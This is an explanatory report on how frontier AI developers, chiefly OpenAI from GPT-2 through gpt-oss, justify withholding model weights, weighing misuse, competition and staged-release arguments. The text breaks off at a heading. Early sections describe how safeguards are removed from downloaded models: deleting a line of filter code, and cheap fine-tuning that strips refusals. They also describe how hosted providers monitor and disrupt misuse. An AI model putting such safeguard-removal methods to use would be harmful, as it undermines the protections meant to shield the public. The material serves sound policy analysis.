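# How frontier AI developers publicly justify withholding model weights

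## What withholding weights means and which reasons are given for it

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict text, images or other data well. Anyone who has the weights and a short program to run them effectively has the model. A developer can post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them on private servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (an API), which makes it closed. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability of their time, and American developers generally keep the weights of theirs private. OpenAI and Google publish weights only for less capable models, as Scientific American reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

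Most of the arguments about publishing weights depend on two facts, that weights are easy to copy and that they are very expensive to make. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual file at under 256 gigabytes, which a person can share without leaving a trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

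### What a download allows and a host prevents

A hospital that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines to summarise patient records, so no record leaves the building. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own notes and keep the same version for as long as it likes. If it rents a closed model instead, it must send data to the provider, accept the provider's rules about what the model will answer, and find a replacement when the provider retires the model.

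Someone planning a cyberattack has the same freedoms. Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts. Filters usually sit in the code around the model, so a downloader can leave them out. Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line of code removed the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that not every attacker needs the skill to do this, because one competent team can strip a model's safeguards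 and post the result for everyone else. The Chinese developer Z.ai wrote the framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

A developer that hosts its model and withholds the weights can watch for abuse, close accounts, repair a flaw for all users at once and switch the model off. Anthropic, for example, runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). A developer that has published weights can do almost none of this. It can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Download sites can remove the model, which stops casual users but doesn't affect existing copies. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one.

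The contrast is less sharp in practice. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used such a service to remove a closed model's refusals. A host that sees a request to find flaws in software often can't tell whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware than a private person owns. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues more generally that publishing a model doesn't by itself give people real access to it, since access also depends on resources and on how usable and useful the system is.

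### Open weights, open source and the options in between

"'Open weight' is not the same as 'open source'," the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for open-source software, also publishes *The Open Source AI Definition*. Under that definition, weights count as open source only if the developer also supplies the code that produced them and information about the training data. Licence restrictions matter too. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but by the Initiative's standard it was only an open-weight model. Its licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using it commercially and barred everyone from training other language models on its outputs.

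Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example from Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a web page or chat app | Midjourney |
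| Cloud or API | Queries from the user's own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, while other parts such as training data may stay private | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Open-weight models belong at the downloadable level and open-source models at the fully open one. Today's closed flagship models mostly sit at the hosted and API levels, so a developer can withhold weights and still serve hundreds of millions of people. The staged level describes movement along the range and takes two forms. In a staged release, the developer publishes weights in steps, usually smaller versions first, while watching for harm. In staged access, the weights stay private and the developer gives more users access over time. Partial restrictions on downloads have a poor record. Stable Diffusion's weights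 leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version, and Meta's first LLaMA, meant for approved researchers, leaked within about a week.

### Four families of reasons

Developers who keep weights private cite concerns about misuse, theft and copying, or competition, or they cite the value of proceeding step by step. Many cite several of these reasons, but each depends on different facts.

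The misuse argument depends on more assumptions than the others. It assumes that the model can give real help to someone planning serious harm, that safeguards on a hosted service would stop much of that help, that people with the weights could remove those safeguards, and that the attacker could not get equal help elsewhere. If all four hold, publishing the weights causes harm that hosting would have prevented. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a short version of this argument in July 2026, saying that open-weight models are very hard to put guardrails on, hard to monitor in use, and impossible to withdraw. He did not address whether attackers could get equal help elsewhere, which is what most of the dispute is about.

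One reason for withholding weights is to keep rival companies and hostile states from acquiring a model's capabilities. With the weights, they would avoid the cost of training and could remove the model's safeguards. Developers therefore spend money on weight security, the measures that keep private weights from being stolen, and publishing the weights would give them to the same recipients those measures are meant to stop. The argument for withholding is weaker against distillation, a form of copying in which one model learns from another's outputs, because a hosted service already sells those outputs.

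The commercial reason for withholding weights is simpler. A developer spends heavily on training and earns the money back by selling access. Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model without having paid for the training. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse among the reasons for holding back parts of a system. Whether publishing weights costs a developer money depends on its circumstances, though. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, had so little computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after the model's debut. With the weights public, other firms could serve customers Moonshot couldn't, and Moonshot could still sell its own subscriptions.

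The case for staged access is that nobody can predict everything people will do with a new model, and a release of weights can't be undone. While the weights are private, the developer can narrow access if trouble appears and widen it if none does. This is a good argument for waiting but not for never publishing, so a developer who relies on it should explain what the next step is and what would trigger it.

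### Marginal risk and the case for caution

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for assessing it, borrowed from computer security. The analyst first names the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. The analyst then describes how large the risk is without open-weight models, and which defences already exist. The fourth step is to present evidence that open weights increase the risk. Finally, the analyst assesses how easily defenders could adapt and states which assumptions the answer depends on.

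Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They rated it low for attackers using a model to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models and knew their own systems better, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They rated the marginal risk considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without consent, and thought defence would be hard. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, the models ran on a laptop, and there were already victims. The rating for software flaws applies to the models of early 2024, and it assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

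Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The incomplete studies could not by themselves show that open weights had added to the risk, but Kapoor and colleagues say this doesn't make the studies wrong. They also concede that their procedure can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against harms and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

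The cybersecurity discussion in Seger and colleagues' paper was one of the incomplete analyses, but the paper remains a careful statement of the case for caution. They accept that openness has served software well, since volunteers can patch the bugs people find and users install the patches. They doubt that this carries over to highly capable models, because flaws in a model take long research to understand, fixes are often not straightforward, and an attacker has every reason to keep the unrepaired version. They also argue that developers can secure many of the benefits of openness by other means, such as special access for researchers and auditors. They conclude only that some models "likely to be developed in the near future" should stay closed at first, and they grant that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet extremely dangerous.

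Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about what to do while evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want proof of added harm before anyone treats a release as dangerous. Seger and colleagues answer, in effect, that proof may arrive after a release that nobody can undo. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a position closer to Kapoor's. It found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but said the government should build the capacity to monitor and act. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear.

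Judgments of marginal risk also depend on the choice of baseline. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every model passes when compared with its predecessor, even though the tenth may be alarming when compared with a world without modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent in stating which comparison they use. Marginal-risk reasoning is not confined to one side of the debate over releasing weights. The Next Web reported that when an export-control order was applied to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company objected that the capability at issue was widely available from other models.

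### What critics say, and how to test a reason

Critics of withholding make four main claims. The first is that closed models concentrate power over an important technology in a few firms. Elizabeth Seger herself now calls this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. The second is that outsiders can't properly examine a system they can only query, so faults may go unseen. The third is that customers become dependent on a supplier that can change prices, rules or the model itself. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter that dozens of other companies also signed, makes these three points, although the signatories admit that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. The fourth claim is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they regulate, here by burdening open-weight rivals.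 In a passage reproduced by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused companies that would rather not compete with open source of persuading policymakers that large models are dangerous enough to need licences.

Ng may be right about motives, but that wouldn't remove the danger. A firm that sells closed models profits if people fear open ones, but its profits don't change how cheaply someone can strip a model's refusals, which academic researchers with no model to sell have measured. The critics have interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi observes that the chipmaker Nvidia gains when many customers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, though he still finds important arguments on the open side. A company with several true reasons for a decision will tend to publicise the one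 that sounds best, so the stated reason may be true without being the deciding one.

Three checks help with that. One is whether the developer gave the reason before critics demanded openness or only afterwards. A reason given before anyone asked for one is less likely to be an excuse. The relevant date is that of the first statement, not the most quoted one. Amodei's July 2026 essay answered accusations that Anthropic was protecting its business, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), but he could point to an essay from six months earlier that raised the same worries. A late reason proves little by itself, since people often explain themselves only when asked.

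Another check is to compare what a developer tells different audiences. Investors want to know how a company will protect its revenue, while regulators ask about public safety, so some difference in emphasis is normal. The difference is informative when a developer tells the public that it withholds weights only for safety but tells shareholders that private weights are its competitive advantage. Both reasons can be real, but the statement to shareholders contradicts the claim that safety is the only one.

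The most demanding test of a developer's stated reasons is whether its conduct changes when the facts do. Each kind of reason stops applying to a given model at some point. Concern about misuse loses most of its force once an equally capable open-weight model is available, which now tends to happen within months. Fear of copying fades when rivals have caught up, and the commercial reason fades when the model no longer earns anything. Staged access stops being a reason once the last stage is complete. Developers already accept this kind of reasoning where it reduces their own obligations. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, refer in their safety policies to risk relative to competitors' models. In practice this could let them relax their safeguards if a rival released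 a similar model with weaker ones. One would expect such a release to also affect whether they keep withholding old weights. A developer might still have grounds to withhold them, for instance because attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in related closed models, but it would have to state that new reason.

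## OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI is the earliest and best-documented case. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and talked of sharing its work widely. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months before publishing them. It launched GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023 as hosted services and kept their weights private. Critics say OpenAI used safety to excuse a business decision. OpenAI says its founders always expected it to become less open. Readers can check both accounts against OpenAI's public statements from each stage and private emails that came out through a lawsuit.

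### GPT-2: nine months of withholding

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, individual weights) trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. On familiar subjects, about half its samples were reasonable, and some stayed coherent for a page or more. OpenAI said it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and listed four such applications: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

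OpenAI called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing, but said that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI also pointed to its Charter, a statement of principles published nearly a year before it announced GPT-2, which predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

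In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. In May it announced a plan to publish successively larger versions, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's stance. By November OpenAI was calling this plan "our original staged release plan". It took the last step on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

| Month in 2019 | Version published | Published with it |
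|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating samples |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | First version of OpenAI's report and a template contract for sharing models privately |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Updated report and a stronger detector |

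OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions.

At each step, OpenAI considered how much publication would add to the existing danger, which is the question of marginal risk under another name. In May it judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. It also considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others would publish their own models, and the legitimate demand. In an August update, OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish the full model in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. The update told outsiders what the next step was and what would stop it, as a step-by-step argument requires.

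Meanwhile, four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, partnered with OpenAI to study GPT-2. Some received the model under a non-commercial contract, and others could only generate samples from it through a secure interface. OpenAI found the negotiations slow and concluded that no standard way of sharing a model would suit everyone.

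### What OpenAI found out about misuse

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported what OpenAI and its partners had learned. They sorted possible attackers into three groups: people with little skill, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded professionals such as state hacking teams. Then they monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

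Researchers found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was doing so, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and only a few set out explicit plans. The researchers attributed the early interest to press coverage of the launch. As of November, they still had not seen anyone writing code or documentation for an attack.

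Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of monitoring could not reveal much about the professionals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The absence of misuse was also weaker evidence about the full model than about the smaller versions, because those were all the public had for most of the nine months.

Tests of what GPT-2 could do were more worrying. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned it on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist) and found that it could produce propaganda consistent with each ideology. OpenAI's stronger detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the August update had suggested that a system in real use would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. When the Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2, the full model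 scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model, because most of the ability to deceive was already public.

In its November post, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, withholding the weights was also achieving little. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, students at Brown University had published a similar model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable for GPT-2, since OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could rebuild it.

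OpenAI therefore changed its conduct in response to new facts. It had said it feared misuse of GPT-2, and it published the weights after it found no misuse in its limited monitoring and others had built comparable models.

### Publicity or precedent

Much of the press described GPT-2 as research "too dangerous to release", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* but absent from OpenAI's announcement. Some critics accused OpenAI of generating hype, an accusation that KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed. Its author, a former OpenAI intern who had worked on dialogue systems, was shocked by how good the samples were, so the model at least was not empty hype. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up, but left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

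Researchers disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because its author thought that side had received little thoughtful attention, but it did not say that OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers must consider how others will misuse what they publish.

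In August 2019, MIT Technology Review asked both sides about the publicity around GPT-2's limited release. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the publicity. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the aim had been to set a precedent. OpenAI had said in its February announcement that it wanted its experiment to serve as a case study for later decisions about model release, which supports Clark's account.

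OpenAI's behaviour after the headlines also supports his view. Other developers released larger language models between August and November, which made the full GPT-2 less remarkable, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". Some others followed its example. Hugging Face, which builds language software, held back some of its models. A team from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington released its news generator, GROVER, in stages. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, rebuilt GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking with researchers.

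If OpenAI withheld GPT-2 largely as practice for more dangerous models, as the precedent defence holds, then the danger of GPT-2 itself mattered less than most readers of the February announcement would have supposed. The announcement gave both reasons, but misuse appeared in the opening paragraph and the hope of setting an example much further down.

### GPT-3: a paid interface instead of a download

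In November 2019 OpenAI hoped that its test case would be useful to "developers of future powerful models", but it did not repeat the process when it offered such a model itself seven months later. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced an API through which approved customers could send text to GPT-3 and get text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse but now wanted to sell the technology to businesses.

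In its API announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. The first was commercial. Selling the technology, it said, "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". OpenAI did not explain why this required keeping the weights private, but if they had been public, it would have had to compete with other sellers of GPT-3.

OpenAI next argued that many of the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used them, and that an API would make them available to smaller ones. This explains why OpenAI offered an API but not why it withheld the weights, because it could have done both. A small firm could still have rented access, and a university with enough computers could have run its own copy. The argument is about access, not safety or, on its face, commercial interest.

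Only the last reason was about safety. With an API, OpenAI could respond to misuse of a model. OpenAI wrote that because it could not predict how people would use GPT-3, a hosted service "feels inherently safer" than a release it could not adjust afterwards. VentureBeat quoted this passage when it covered the launch, so the passage predates OpenAI's September update to the page.

OpenAI acted on its safety reason for withholding the weights by imposing controls that would have been impossible if people could download the model. It started with a private beta, reviewed each application before it could go live, and asked developers who their users were and how they would deal with misuse. It considered applications especially risky if they let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. It also promised to cut off customers whose products caused harm, including harassment, deception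 and radicalisation.

Withholding the weights also limited outside researchers. OpenAI opened a programme for academics, starting with "a very limited number", and received tens of thousands of applications. Any of those applicants could already download the full GPT-2 weights and study them without asking.

OpenAI cited misuse in both 2019 and 2020, but its argument changed. In 2019 it named particular dangers, looked for them, and published GPT-2's weights when it did not find them. In 2020 it relied on the general case for staged access, which applies to every new model and so could not lapse as the earlier concern had. OpenAI said that it would "broaden access over time", but it did not describe a stage at which GPT-3's weights would become public.

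When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for views on open weights in 2024, OpenAI (2024) repeated two of its reasons for the GPT-3 decision, revenue and the ability to respond to misuse, in the words it had used in 2020. It left out the argument about size. OpenAI was therefore as open with the government about its commercial motive for withholding GPT-3 as it had been with its customers. OpenAI also described the API in the comment as its first product. In 2019 it had no sales for public weights to undercut, so it had less revenue at stake in basing its decision about GPT-2 on evidence than it would with any later model.

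### GPT-4: the competitive landscape

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report that omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, the makeup of the training data, and the training method. OpenAI explained these omissions in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

That sentence covers technical details and does not mention weights, although people often cite it as OpenAI's reason for keeping GPT-4's weights private. Either reason would apply with more force to the weights than to the details, because a rival with the weights would have GPT-4 itself and would not need to find the chips and money to train a similar model. But OpenAI did not make that argument there. By 2023 it had been selling access to models with private weights for almost three years, and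 it normally launched new models as a hosted service.

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in two interviews that week. Kahn (2023) reported for Fortune, in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says ...*, that the secrecy was mainly due to competition. "It is simply a competitive environment," Sutskever told him, and OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to reproduce its work quickly. Sutskever said safety would become a reason later, when more capable models could easily do great harm and it would be important to limit what outsiders knew about making them.

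Sutskever again ranked competition above safety when speaking to The Verge, calling safety "not yet as salient a reason" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He expected that to change as models became more powerful. Asked why OpenAI had abandoned its earlier approach, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He also moved from technical details to open-sourcing in general, predicting that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". In January 2025, however, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing (Fortune, 2025).

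The two interviews are valuable because Sutskever was speaking against his company's interest. OpenAI's own report had given a safety reason, which would have sounded better, but he said it was the lesser reason for the time being. He was explaining why OpenAI withheld information about GPT-4, however, and his ranking may not apply to the weights. Someone could reasonably think that the details were mainly a commercial secret while the weights were already a safety matter, because the host loses control of a model once others download it.

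In a 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, it argued, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines and OpenAI would never have seen them. This is a real advantage of hosting, but in the same document OpenAI conceded that people can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and added that today this "difference in mitigation ability has limited consequences" because it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky. It cited its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, which had found no significant marginal risk.

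A year after the launch, OpenAI still said the serious danger lay in later models, as Sutskever had. It told the government that sales pay for research, but it did not repeat his main point, that it feared being copied. What OpenAI told officials therefore differed modestly from what it told reporters, since it had already given the competitive reason publicly in the GPT-4 report.

Critics in 2023 mostly objected to the missing information. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI was entitled to make a business decision but thought this one set a bad precedent. Others criticized the company's name. Fortune (2023) quoted the founder of a German start-up who suggested asking OpenAI whether it would consider changing its name. Sutskever acknowledged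 merit in the argument that openness helps people develop safeguards, and said it would be good for more people to study the models. OpenAI responded by giving selected academic and research institutions access.

Some critics suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid lawsuits, a reason it had not given. Language models learn from text that may be under copyright, and describing the training data could invite legal claims. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever said that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Legal risk is a plausible motive for hiding the dataset, but it has less to do with the weights.

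### The 2016 email

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. OpenAI responded on 5 March 2024 by publishing some of his old correspondence in a post titled *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). The most quoted item is an email of 2 January 2016 in which Sutskever told Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. Sutskever explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

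The full exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. It began when someone whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and linked to an essay arguing this. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He wrote that the essay described the risk of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system very rapidly becomes far more capable. By his summary, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind first.

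Sutskever was therefore answering a critic of openness, years before OpenAI faced critics who wanted more of it, so it is hard to dismiss the safety reason as something OpenAI invented in 2019 or 2023. The founders also discussed limits on openness in other emails. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, and that November he wanted bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk replied that the answer sounded good.

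In the body of its 2024 post, OpenAI ends its quotation from Sutskever's email at "the science" with an ellipsis. In the omitted part, which is in brackets, Sutskever calls sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it would help OpenAI recruit. OpenAI was then competing with Google and Facebook for a small number of researchers and could not match their pay. Musk had written a few weeks earlier that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Openness was thus partly a competitive tactic from the start, and it became a disadvantage once OpenAI had a lead and a product to protect.

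The email is also hard to reconcile with what Sutskever said in 2023. His "We were wrong" describes a change of mind, but OpenAI's 2024 post describes a plan to share its work for a while and then stop. Both may be partly true, since Sutskever could have expected OpenAI to become less open and later decided that it had waited too long. But people had some reason to take OpenAI for an open-source project. The public had no access to the email in 2019 or 2023, and a draft of the launch announcement described spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible" without mentioning any plan to become less open.

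Sutskever's email was about "the science", meaning research and methods. It fits OpenAI's later withholding of technical details about GPT-4 quite closely, but it fits GPT-2 less well, because OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2's method and withheld the weights.

### Openness at the 2026 trial

Musk's case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified that he had wanted the opposite of Google, which to him meant "an open-source nonprofit" (Emirates 24|7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). His lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology as its founding charter required (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of any promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia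 Inquirer, 2026).

According to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, Savitt questioned Musk about the 2016 emails on what to open-source, including the one Musk had answered with "yup". Savitt then asked whether xAI, the rival company Musk founded in 2023, had open-sourced its advanced Grok models. "No, but it will," Musk said. The exchange damaged Musk's standing as a champion of openness, but it has no bearing on why OpenAI withheld its weights.

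KTVU's *Live updates* paraphrased OpenAI's side as saying in closing arguments that the company had publicly removed the "open source" mission from its certification to avoid accelerating its competitors' progress. A live blog's paraphrase is weak evidence of the exact words, and the wording is ambiguous. A company may want to slow its competitors to make more money, or because it thinks a race to build powerful AI is dangerous. Either way, the explanation is closer to the one Sutskever gave in 2023 than to the misuse reason given in 2019.

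On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court did not decide who was right about openness. Musk said he would appeal.

### Whether the reason changed

OpenAI's public explanation changed most between November 2019 and June 2020, when the company added a commercial reason and stopped presenting private weights as a temporary measure. Between 2020 and 2023, little changed except the emphasis. The API launch announcement had listed revenue first and misuse last, and in 2023 Sutskever still put commercial reasons ahead of safety, although he cited copying by rivals rather than the need to pay for research.

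Safety was among OpenAI's reasons throughout, but the dangers its staff worried about changed. In 2016 Sutskever worried that shared research would help somebody build an uncontrollable AI. The GPT-2 team worried about fake news and spam, and the GPT-3 team about uses it could not foresee. In 2023 Sutskever returned to the dangers of much more powerful systems, which he did not think had arrived. OpenAI had long expected to share less as AI grew more capable, but that doesn't explain why competition was its main reason for secrecy about GPT-4, when by its own account the serious dangers still lay ahead.

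OpenAI gave away the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, which it would probably not have done if it had been protecting the model as a commercial asset. It may still have had undisclosed commercial motives that year. By its own account, its leaders and Musk had agreed in late 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise the billions their research would cost.

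## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and the flagship models it left closed

After publishing the full GPT-2 in November 2019, OpenAI went almost six years without releasing the weights of another language model. It released some specialised models in that time, such as the speech transcriber Whisper. On 5 August 2025, it published two language models under the name gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured the result. OpenAI had not described such a test when it explained why it would offer GPT-3 only through an API.

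### Why OpenAI changed course

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned well and cost much less than its American rivals. At the end of the month, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights. His reply that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" became famous, but the rest of it was more guarded. He gave this as a personal opinion, adding that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority" (Willison, 2025). He also admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's advantage, writing that OpenAI would keep producing better models but with "less of a lead" than in earlier years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

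On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open model within months. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, asked people in the industry why. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks pointed to customers whom OpenAI couldn't reach through an API, such as a bank that won't let its data leave its own machines. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, thought an open model could help sell the closed ones, because OpenAI could then handle the parts of a project that had to run on a customer's own hardware. But Rao expected the model to be big but not too big, because OpenAI couldn't afford to give away a model that competed with the ones it sold.

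Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave a more political explanation on LinkedIn the same day. He argued that the United States needed a balance of open and closed models to prevail over Chinese AI. He said open models would give developers everywhere American tools, while closed ones had "important safeguards that protect America's strategic advantage and prevent misuse". Rao thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides", since it still called open models dangerous but wanted the influence they bring. Lehane's position is consistent if OpenAI can say which models are too dangerous to open, but he gave no criterion in his post.

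OpenAI then delayed the release twice. In June, Altman attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" (Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). In July, he postponed a launch planned for the following week, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas" because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). His colleague Aidan Clark wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model as it retires hosted ones (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Altman called the situation "new for us", although OpenAI had faced it before with GPT-2.

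The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI said the larger model performed close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that it sold through its API. It did not publish the training data for either gpt-oss model. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) said that open models would help organisations that lacked the money or flexibility to use closed ones, and that American open models would spread "democratic AI rails". It also called open models a complement to OpenAI's hosted models.

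OpenAI gave away little that a competitor could use. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis noted that OpenAI built gpt-oss only from publicly known architectural components, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). Goldman also noticed that OpenAI declined to benchmark gpt-oss against Chinese open models at the launch. OpenAI did compare them in its safety documents, where the Chinese models' strong scores helped its case.

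### Testing the worst case

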